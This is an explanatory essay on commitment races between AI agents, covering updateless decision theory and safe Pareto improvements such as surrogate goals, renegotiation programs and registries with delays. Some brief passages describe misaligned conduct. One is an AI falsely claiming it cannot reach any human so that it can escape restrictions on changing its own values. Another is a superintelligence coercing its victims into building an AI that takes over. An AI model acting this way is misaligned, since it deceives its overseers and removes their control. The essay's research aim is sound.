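Kokotajlo accepts that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these situations well. His argument was about agents that judge each choice only by its consequences, and he isn't confident that developers will avoid building them. Many experts still describe rationality as responding in the best way to whatever the other side does. Developers might design an AI on this principle, or an AI might learn it from its environment early in its development. The principle works well when an agent acts alone and in many dealings with others, so training might never correct it. By the time the AI could adopt a better principle, it might already be thinking about commitment races and feel pressure to act.

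He is nevertheless fairly optimistic, mainly because real agents don't start out as pure calculators unless somebody makes them that way. People get angry at bullies, and cultures have developed ideas of fairness that help strangers deal with each other without rewarding exploitation. An AI can learn these defences from history or from its own experience. It might also have a part that checks every plan for signs that someone is exploiting the AI. This check would have to withstand opponents that search for tricks it misses. If it were clumsy, it could also reject good deals.

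Kokotajlo adds that agents who only calculate consequences attract bullies, so one that understands its position has a reason to become a different kind of agent. As more agents resist, bullying leads to more fights and fewer gains.

Some experiments support this. In the market game that Huck and colleagues ran, followers gave up profit to punish greedy leaders, and the language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession. But the models that Cobben and colleagues tested often took advantage of a rival that a contract bound to swerve, as a purely calculating agent would. So current models seem to have some of the human resistance to threats, but they also exploit others when they expect no resistance.

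#### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less hopeful. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and thinks everyone who tried to solve it got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general theory of choice, even an informal one. Dai thinks the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky replied that he had only described properties a solution should have and didn't know how to derive one from first principles.

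Dai also questions whether AI systems will do better than people. Many people give in to threats, including imaginary ones such as hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learns from people, or leaves these decisions to them, might do about as badly. It could do worse, since future threats may be unlike any people have faced.

Kokotajlo answered that society mostly works despite these weaknesses. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai thinks exploitation by a superintelligence could be far worse than what powerful people do to others today. Human exploiters need living workers and have to worry about rebellion, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

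The two agree that if AI systems leave such decisions to people, they will probably handle them about as well as those people do. Kokotajlo said he thinks a good part of the risk of terrible conflict comes from this scenario. But an AI that learns from people could in principle surpass them.

### Opponents that have already committed

The rule of refusing at random deters only agents that take it into account. DiGiovanni argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same rule, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to yours. He thinks neither assumption is safe. You follow the rule because you don't want your behaviour to depend on the other side's demands, and the other side may think the same way about you.

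Suppose A believes that 90% of agents always give in and that the other 10% follow Yudkowsky's rule. It expects about 6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 5/6) = $5.90 from a binding demand for $6, compared with $5 from a fair one, so it commits before learning whom it will face. If it then meets B, which follows the rule, there is a one-in-six chance that both get nothing. A's commitment was still a sensible bet given its beliefs. Those beliefs might be wrong, but A may avoid checking them because an agent that looks too closely at others can lose its bargaining power.

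Martín Soto, who has also worked on these theories, raised a related problem in the same discussion. B's rule punishes A for asking too much, but A could adopt a rule that punishes B for having the wrong standard of fairness, in the hope that B will adopt A's. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't reward each other for trying to be one step more sophisticated. He said that if an opponent tries, you can refuse, and no further step it takes will change your answer. Soto pointed out that the agent that refuses also loses money, and asked why most superintelligent AIs should share Yudkowsky's intuition about when to refuse.

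#### Would such opponents be rare?

Kokotajlo distinguishes between exploiting an agent and hurting it. Nobody can exploit a rock, because nobody can get anything from it by threatening it. An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited either, but an opponent that has already committed to a threat may still carry it out and hurt the agent. DiGiovanni accepts this distinction but adds that the commitment can have looked profitable when the opponent made it.

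They also agree that such opponents would probably be rare. A wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, so aggressive demands are riskier. DiGiovanni thinks only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would take this gamble. He expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, but warns that AI systems could have very unusual values and that nobody should be too confident about what all of them would risk.

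How reassuring this is depends on the stakes. If one opponent in a thousand has bound itself in this way and a clash costs $10, the average loss is one cent per encounter. But if a clash would destroy everything both sides have, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is a serious risk.

### Updateless agents

An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it received its information, so it seems to get the benefits of early commitment without having to hurry. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, by Soto (2024), explains this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after heads.

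Before the toss, you would like to commit to paying, which is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. An ordinary agent would refuse at that point, and because the predictor foresees this, the agent gets nothing after tails. An updateless agent pays without having made any promise, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

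Refusing a demand for $6 is similar. It loses B money in its actual situation, but B refuses because the policy earns B more overall across all the situations it might have faced. If B is updateless, and others can tell, it doesn't have to announce its policy early. It can think as long as it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to.

But what "looked best" depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Kokotajlo had compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, some of which could be terrible. If an agent becomes updateless while believing that almost everybody gives in, its best policy may be to demand $9 and never back down. It will then keep to this policy even after learning that most agents resist. DiGiovanni notes that when two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both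 move at once.

Soto describes this as a trade-off. An agent that lets new information change its actions can avoid commitments that clash with another agent's, but others can exploit its flexibility. Ignoring new information makes an agent harder to exploit, but then everything depends on whether its early beliefs are right. Soto imagines an agent that thinks about commitment races for three seconds, then commits to being aggressive so that it won't learn anything that might weaken its position.

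Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. It can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which information may change its actions, and it can get this wrong. Learning everything first and then choosing what to use doesn't help, because that choice would depend on what the agent had learned.

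Much greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto notes that as an AI improves, it gets better at beating humans at the board game Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more than their share, and it isn't obvious which will improve faster. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent AIs will easily avoid commitment races when they deal with each other.

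It is also unclear whether updateless or flexible agents would do better over time. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who bet everything whenever the odds look good. Updateless agents may win a great deal, but flexible agents could outlast them, unless they lose too much to exploitation first.

### Keeping an open mind

An agent can also fail to think of a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin address this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). In their version of Chicken, an agent, Alice, faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. If they crash, she gets −10. If she always goes straight, the driver foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing the driver go straight, the driver goes straight and she gets −1. So Alice adopts the policy of always going straight.

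Then she sees the other driver going straight anyway, and realizes for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this discovery and crashes. An open-minded one asks which policy it would have chosen at the start if it had known that crazy drivers exist. Suppose Alice would then have given a probability *p* to the other driver being crazy. Always going straight would be worth −10*p* and swerving −1, so she should swerve if *p* is greater than 1/10. If *p* is 0.3, her old policy is worth −3.

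Alice only corrects the starting point from which she judges her policies. Unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't conclude that she must be facing a crazy driver just because the car is coming towards her. So if *p* is 0.05, she still goes straight, even though she can see that the other driver hasn't swerved.

But an opponent can exploit open-mindedness. A normal driver who predicts that Alice will change her mind can go straight to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. Alice then gets −1, although the same driver would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. She could refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering might let someone exploit her, but then she would also keep going straight against drivers who really are crazy.

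Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best given everything it has thought of and be fully protected from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that it follow the policy. That seems sensible when a crash is ten times as bad as yielding, though an agent that met many normal drivers and hardly any crazy ones might regret it. Their proposal also leaves open how an agent should set the probability of something it has only just thought of.

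### A solution that lasted four days

In April 2025, a forum post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no reason to hurry. The post is mainly about agents so far apart that they can learn of each other's commitments only by simulating each other. Such an agent can think for as long as it wants, commit to a reasonable demand, and only then look at what the other side has done. It only has to commit before it looks and before its own reasoning becomes too complicated for others to simulate.

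Since neither side sees the other's demand before committing, their demands may overlap slightly. The post therefore proposes a graduated punishment. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie to a small misjudgement.

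The second part of the punishment is necessary because without it an agent could claim 70% at no risk. If the other side asked for only 30%, the claim would succeed, and otherwise the agent would still keep 49%. But the formula is harsh when the overlap is large. If both agents claim 55%, they get 35% each, and if both claim 60%, they get only 20% each.

The day after publishing the post, its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. While thinking about what to commit to, an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately and so learn too much before committing.

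Three days later, the author found a flaw that might be fatal. An agent that follows the plan could add an exception, under which it yields to any opponent that bound itself before knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because it avoids fights with opponents that can no longer change, and it can't encourage anyone to become such an opponent, since it covers only those who didn't know about it. But if many agents reason like this, an agent does very well by rushing into an extreme demand without thinking about how others will respond, so the race to commit returns.

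A commenter suggested that refusal could still work, because an agent that turns itself into a rock with an ultimatum has decided to do so, and refusing the rock punishes that decision. If many greedy agents tried this trick and hid their origins, others would learn to suspect all rocks. The post's author thought this might be right but wasn't sure, since the refusal has to influence agents that may be too simple to predict it. A more modest claim survived, which is that graduated punishments can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

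### Disagreements about theory and about AI systems

Part of this dispute is theoretical. Nobody has found a general rule that protects an agent from early commitments, avoids clashes with agents that have different ideas of fairness, and works whatever the agent initially believed. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently smart agents will have some way to do all this, while Dai doubts that a good solution exists even in theory. Soto thinks the trade-off between learning and resisting pressure is unavoidable in general, although agents may find good practical answers in the situations they actually face. Whether it is rational to refuse a threat that the other side will certainly carry out is also a theoretical question that experiments can't settle.

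The rest of the answer depends on how many AI systems will give in to binding demands, whether they will share a standard of fairness, and whether they will be able to bind themselves before they understand these problems. Researchers could measure some of this now, for example by presenting language models with binding demands for $6 or $9 out of $10 and counting how often they accept.

DiGiovanni would leave some of the problem of commitment races to more capable AIs, including the choice of a bargaining strategy, provided that people first put safeguards in place. One such safeguard is a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. But DiGiovanni warns that AIs that are skilled at other tasks may not be as good at handling commitment races, and that people may build bad commitments into early systems before those systems are able to object.

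## How can agents keep useful commitments and avoid harmful ones?

Two agents who want to avoid a crash in Chicken could agree beforehand to toss a coin to decide who goes straight. With the payoffs used earlier, each would expect 1 point. But an agent that is confident the other will swerve expects 1.5 points without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign. If both are confident, there is no agreement that both prefer to playing without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that even an agent with doubts may claim to be confident, because admitting doubt would weaken its position.

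A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Whether the coin toss is one depends on what would have happened without it, which the two agents disagree about. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. They can therefore accept it without settling the disagreement. The usual method is to make a clash less harmful while the agents go on bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

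*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with odds equal to each side's chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as in the earlier example, two evenly matched states get 0.5 each on average instead of 0.4. They can do this without agreeing on a fair border, but they still have to agree on the odds, and they may fail to if they bluff about their strength.

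### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats against the agent no longer hurt the owner. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business. Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her running those advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as likely to work as before, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

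Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the market costs Bob $500 and gains Alice $500, that the advertisements would do $2,000 of damage, and that Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time. Bob loses an average of $1,100 under the ordinary threat and $300 under the substitute. Alice gains an average of $260 in both cases.

This only works if Bob's agent treats the two threats alike. If it gave in to the burning threat 30% of the time, Alice would expect $80 from that threat and go back to advertisements. If it gave in 90% of the time, Bob would leave the market more often than he needs to. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that Alice has a small reason to prefer the harmless threat.

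Bob also has to leave the bargaining to the agent. He doesn't mind if Alice burns her own money, so if he still decides how firmly the agent resists, he will tell it never to give in. The Center therefore thinks the agent should probably adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. The agent then has something to lose from a clash when it chooses its bargaining policy, as Bob would have had.

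Language models can follow this kind of instruction reasonably well. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had given in to the first. They compared three main methods:

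- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure first asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it translate that threat into an ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which it answered both threats alike.

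Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the plain prompt did far worse. The last of the three steps leaves out the fact that the real threat was only to burn money, so the model won't refuse just because refusing would be harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

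The researchers tested old models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and had to adjust the basic instructions before they could test anything. Some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless ones about as often as to real ones. The scenarios also had no live opponent. A real Alice would have to believe that Bob's agent cares about the surrogate goal, and the experiment didn't test how to convince her. Surrogate goals are also harder to apply to more complicated disputes. For example, Bob could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

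### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program leaves an agent's goals alone and changes what happens after bargaining has failed. In simplified form:

```
Renegotiate(opponent's program):
    if the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate:
        do what my default program does
    else:
        work out the result of the two default programs
        if both programs propose the same improvement on it:
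            do my part of the improvement
        else:
            do my part of the default result
```

In the Center's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. By default, A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The renegotiating versions make the same demands, but when these prove incompatible, both propose that each side attempt to take over without a doomsday device. That outcome is still bad, but both prefer it to the default.

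The two programs have to propose the same improvement, which could simply reproduce the original dispute. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have a partial solution, which they illustrate with two assistants scheduling a meeting:

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

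Suppose A insists on slot 1 and B on slot 2, so there is no meeting. Their solution has each program submit a list of outcomes it would accept instead:

1. If B had conceded completely, they would have met in slot 1 and B would have got 1.
2. A can therefore add to its list any outcome that gives B exactly 1 and leaves A no worse off than if A had conceded. Slot 3 is one.
3. This doesn't reward B for holding out, because B could have got 1 by conceding.
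4. B reasons the same way and also lists slot 3.
5. The lists overlap, so the two meet in slot 3 and get 1 each.

A program has to adjust its list to its opponent. If B's list included slot 1, A would get 3 points there and might lose two of them by adding slot 3 to its own list. The programs also need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes that appear on both lists, but neither agent has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

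In general, the result is that each agent gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody can improve for one agent without making another worse off. No agent need end up worse off than if it had conceded fully. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each agent can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to a different opponent.
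- The agents choose their programs independently, and both know all the payoffs.
- Each is certain that the other won't bargain harder against it just because it is willing to renegotiate.
- If adding a fallback to its list doesn't change an agent's expected payoff, the agent adds it.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, presents it as a way for transparent agents to avoid catastrophes such as wars between great powers. That framing seems right, because the value of the guarantee depends on how much worse a clash is than conceding fully. If two agents can divide 100 units in any way they like, an agent that concedes fully gets zero. A guarantee of zero units is useless if a clash would also leave each side with zero, but it is worth a lot if the alternative is a war in which each side loses 1,000.

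The assumption about bargaining harder looks like the weakest. The argument for it is that A can offer the fallback only to opponents that don't raise their demands, so any opponent that raised them would lose the fallback. The Center lists two objections. First, B might check only whether A uses this kind of safeguard, ignore the conditions attached, and bargain harder against every agent that uses one. Second, the published algorithm offers the fallback even to opponents that renegotiate more aggressively, so they have little to lose by doing so. The Center thinks this second problem is easy to fix but hasn't yet confirmed it. It also has unpublished work suggesting that the agents may not need to commit independently.

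### Why demands must not rise

Making a clash less costly can leave both agents worse off. In the timing game with a demand of 80, each agent commits 60% of the time and expects 32 units. Suppose a safeguard ensures that a clash pays each side 20 instead of 0:

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 20, 20 | 80, 20 |
| **A waits** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

With the safeguard, committing no longer carries any risk. If B commits, A gets 20 whatever it does, and if B waits, A gets 80 by committing and 50 by waiting. Committing is therefore better for A unless B is certain to commit. Both agents commit, and each gets 20, which is 12 less than the 32 each would expect without the safeguard. If they behaved as before, they would still clash 36% of the time, but each would expect 32 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

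A weaker safeguard also backfires. If each agent gets 10 from a clash, each commits 75% of the time and gets 27.5 on average. An agent that concedes to a demand for 80 gets 20, so the bad result in the table is compatible with a guarantee that nobody does worse than by conceding fully.

Insurers call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people who are insured against accidents may take less care. An agent that foresees it will refuse to take part in a safeguard unless the other side's demands stay the same. The Center is considering two definitions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% had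 it known there would be no safeguard, meets only the first definition. The Center hasn't settled whether the second is necessary. The timing game suggests that it matters, because planning around the safeguard is what makes the agents do worse in that game.

#### Changing all the payoffs in proportion

The safeguard in the timing game fails because it improves only the result of a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld improve other outcomes too, so the balance between risk and reward stays the same. One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which player 2 also has an option called Concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 would never choose it, but it produces more points in total than any other outcome.

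The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their papers together. A binding agreement then determines what they actually do and who pays whom:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **1 dares, 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **1 swerves, 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

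If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, for example, player 2 really concedes, and player 1 gives 3 of its 8 points to player 2. Every new payoff lies halfway between the old one and 5. Daring now gains 1 point instead of 2 against an opponent that swerves, and loses 5 instead of 10 against one that also dares. Both numbers have halved, so a player that maximises its expected points dares under the same conditions as before. To keep these incentives intact, the players must still really crash in 5 out of 12 cases when both write "dare".

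Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the exercise with the papers a token game. They tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments offered an improvement much more often than earlier methods. But payments also made it harder to agree on a particular improvement, since the players can use them to shift gains from one to the other.

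All this assumes that players treat games with the same structure in the same way. That is reasonable for ideally rational players but doubtful for today's language models, some of which cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma told as a story but defect when shown the same game as a table.

No proportional change can help in the timing game, because the agents already receive all 100 units between them in three of its four outcomes. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a bet with an outsider. The agents sell a security and agree that, if both commit, they will still collect the 100 units but give them all to whoever holds it. An outsider who expects both to commit 36% of the time would pay up to 36 units for the security. If the agents get that price, each receives 18 units whatever happens, so neither has a reason to change its behaviour. Each then expects 32 units from the game and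 18 from the sale, for a total of 50, as much as if both always waited.

The two agents must sign this agreement before either makes any other commitment. Otherwise, they could raise the price of the security by making a clash more likely. The buyer must also have no influence on how they play. The bet therefore suits agents that have already met and are in no hurry, but in a commitment race, one agent may bind itself before the other knows it exists.

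### Keeping the option open

If safe Pareto improvements make everyone better off, sufficiently capable AIs might adopt them without help. The Center expects they probably will, but worries that early AIs or their developers could close off the option first. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, sets out the Center's plan to prevent this.

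For example, developers might prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against an AI drifting from its developers' intentions. But an AI that lost contact with people during a war could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent further destruction. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. That might be worth having, though an AI that wanted to escape its restrictions would have a reason to claim that it couldn't reach anyone.

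The agenda has three parts. The first is to test whether current models make mistakes that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or failing to look for relevant information when they have the time and tools. The second is to work out when individual agents would agree to such improvements, and to explain to AI companies how to keep them possible with little effort. The third is to find out which parts of this research AI assistants can do reliably.

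Results so far are preliminary. The Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make unwise commitments of this kind, and is building a benchmark of how well they understand the subject (*Summer Update 2026*). Progress is slow because few people work on it. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for further tests and roughly outlines which mistakes are clear enough to count. The agenda's only evidence that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, is anecdotal.

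### A delay before commitments bind

Two AIs, A and B, might commit to incompatible demands before either can see the other's. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if they discover a clash. But the Center argues that if B knows A will withdraw, B can safely demand more, so A may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

The Boomerang protocol tries to solve this by settling in advance which side should withdraw. The name comes from Chicken: a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back and gives the driver one last chance to catch it. The protocol needs a registry of commitments that everyone trusts to record the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. The main rules are:

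1. Every commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. It files this decision in a sealed form that nobody can read until the delay is over.
3. The decision can depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but not on what happens to a later one.

Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gets 10. Alice registers a commitment to go straight. Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Bob can then file the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". If Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he goes straight and gets 10. He could never do better by going straight regardless, since Alice has to decide without seeing what he filed. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her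 commitment and they don't crash.

A further rule lets Alice and Bob improve on this result. Bob might propose that both stop, and that he pay Alice 1 and publicly declare her the braver driver. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice can then make her withdrawal depend on Bob keeping to this proposal, which the third rule would normally forbid.

The protocol prevents the crash but still rewards speed, since Alice wins by being one second faster. It is meant to leave only one race, at the very beginning, and it needs extra rules to prevent other races. An agent that files its decision immediately after registering a commitment hints that it won't withdraw, so agents might compete to file first unless the protocol sets an earliest filing time. Bob could also announce that he will never withdraw and have a trusted intermediary file that decision. Alice might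 then back down, and the advantage would go to whoever made such an arrangement first.

Whoever controls the registry's clock can decide who committed first, a power that blockchain operators have already abused. Agents could also bind themselves elsewhere without any delay, so the protocol helps only if nearly everyone uses the same registry and treats commitments made outside it as suspect. The delay also has to be longer than the other side needs to find and check a commitment, which could take days for a complicated AI system.

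### Limits on duration, scope and revocation

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken commitment. If there is a 2% chance each year that a disastrous situation arises that the agent didn't foresee, the chance that one arises while the commitment is in force is below 10% for a five-year commitment and 64% for a 50-year one.

A commitment that will soon expire is also easier to resist, because the other side can wait. Suppose A has bound itself to demanding 60 of 100 units, a deal loses 1% of its remaining value each day, and the two will split equally once the commitment lapses. B gets 40 by conceding today, but does better by waiting if the commitment lapses within 22 days. If A demands 80, B gets 20 by conceding, so it does better by waiting if the commitment lapses within 91 days. With a 30-day limit on all commitments, A could hold out successfully for 60, but not for 80.

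A limit on duration therefore weakens the greediest demands most. It has almost no effect on a promise to cooperate in a one-off exchange, because that promise only has to hold until the exchange is over. But some valuable promises have to last. If a rising state can bind itself for only five years, a declining rival gets little reassurance about what will happen after that.

Narrowing a commitment's scope has a similar drawback, because every exception gives an agent a new way to avoid its promise and gives others a new fact to verify. In the earlier supply chain example, companies had promised to drop any partner that missed a delivery. They could make an exception for partners whose own suppliers had failed them, but a careless company would then blame its supplier, and somebody would have to check whether this was true.

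#### Who can cancel a commitment

A commitment has little credibility if the agent can cancel it alone, but the agent can often give someone else that power without losing much credibility. If A has promised to cooperate with B, a clause that lets them cancel the promise together is harmless, because B will agree only if it gains. Such a clause is riskier when the commitments are demands. If A and B have each committed to demanding 60 of 100 units, both will want to cancel once they discover the clash. If they expect this from the start, a clash no longer seems harmful, and both have more reason to make high demands.

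Requiring joint consent also doesn't ensure that anyone will propose a better deal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups that had to agree unanimously. One representative chose which of four plans to put to the vote, and two of the plans would have benefited every group. In 60 games, it proposed one of those two only 6 times. When it also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, it did so 31 times. The voters approved every plan that helped everyone, and the representative of a group that would lose points always voted no. The veto therefore protected each group from losses but did little to get mutually beneficial plans proposed. Agents trying to get out of conflicting commitments may have the same difficulty.

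Human approval can mean that a person must approve a commitment before it takes effect, or that a person can cancel it later. Prior approval leaves the commitment as firm as any other once it is made, but the delay matters in a race. An agent whose owner takes an hour to answer will often find that a faster rival has already committed. If a person can cancel the commitment later, the other side has to judge how firmly that person will stand by it. It may threaten the person instead of the agent, and people often give in to threats.

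One compromise would be to let a person cancel an agent's threats at any time, but let only the recipient of a promise release the agent from it. This would weaken threats without weakening promises. It wouldn't cover every case, because a commitment such as "I cooperate if and only if you do" is both a promise to cooperate and a threat to defect.

### Should agents wait until they are wiser?

If agents make bad commitments because they know too little, perhaps they should postpone all bargaining decisions until they know more. The main drawback is that a rival may commit first. In the timing game, an agent that waits while the other commits to 80 gets only 20. The agents could avoid this by jointly committing to a rule such as "I make no demands before a certain date if you are bound by the same rule". Each would then get 50 instead of the 32 it expects from the race. But they have to find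 each other and check the rule before either commits, so an agent can't make this arrangement with a rival it hasn't met.

Waiting can also make safeguards unavailable. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. Other safe Pareto improvements might become harder to arrange once one side has moved, so an agent that moves second may be too late. A conflict could also break out before anyone has put a safeguard in place. The Center therefore worries that broad training against hasty commitments could delay useful ones too, and it looks for specific mistakes instead.

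It seems best for agents to decide how much to demand separately from whether to adopt a safeguard. The demand can usually wait, since a hasty one closes off options and an agent will know more later. There is less to gain from delaying a safeguard that would benefit everyone. Some difficulty remains, because an agent that already has a safeguard may demand more knowing that it exists. A surrogate goal at least leaves the agent with something to lose from a clash, but with a renegotiation program, something else has to keep its demand from rising.

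The proposals address different failures, and most have had little testing:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | What it needs from the other side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate goals** | Threats that harm the target when carried out | Belief that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal | Tests by Oesterheld and colleagues on older language models, without a live opponent |
| **Renegotiation programs** | Incompatible demands that end in disaster | A readable program that also renegotiates | Proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues, with strong assumptions about beliefs |
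| **Token games** | Clashes between agents that disagree about who would win | A joint agreement before either side commits | Proofs and simulated games by Sauerberg and Oesterheld |
| **Boomerang protocol** | Commitments made before the other side's are visible | Use of the same registry | Worked examples |
| **Expiry dates and narrow scope** | Unforeseen situations and long standoffs | Ability to check the terms | Economic models of commitments that lapse |
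| **Cancellation by joint consent** | Mistakes that both sides recognise | Agreement to cancel | Indirect, from voting games by Ali |
| **Human approval** | Commitments an agent should never make | Willingness to wait for an answer | Argument only |
| **Postponement** | Commitments made in ignorance | Willingness to wait as well | Argument only |
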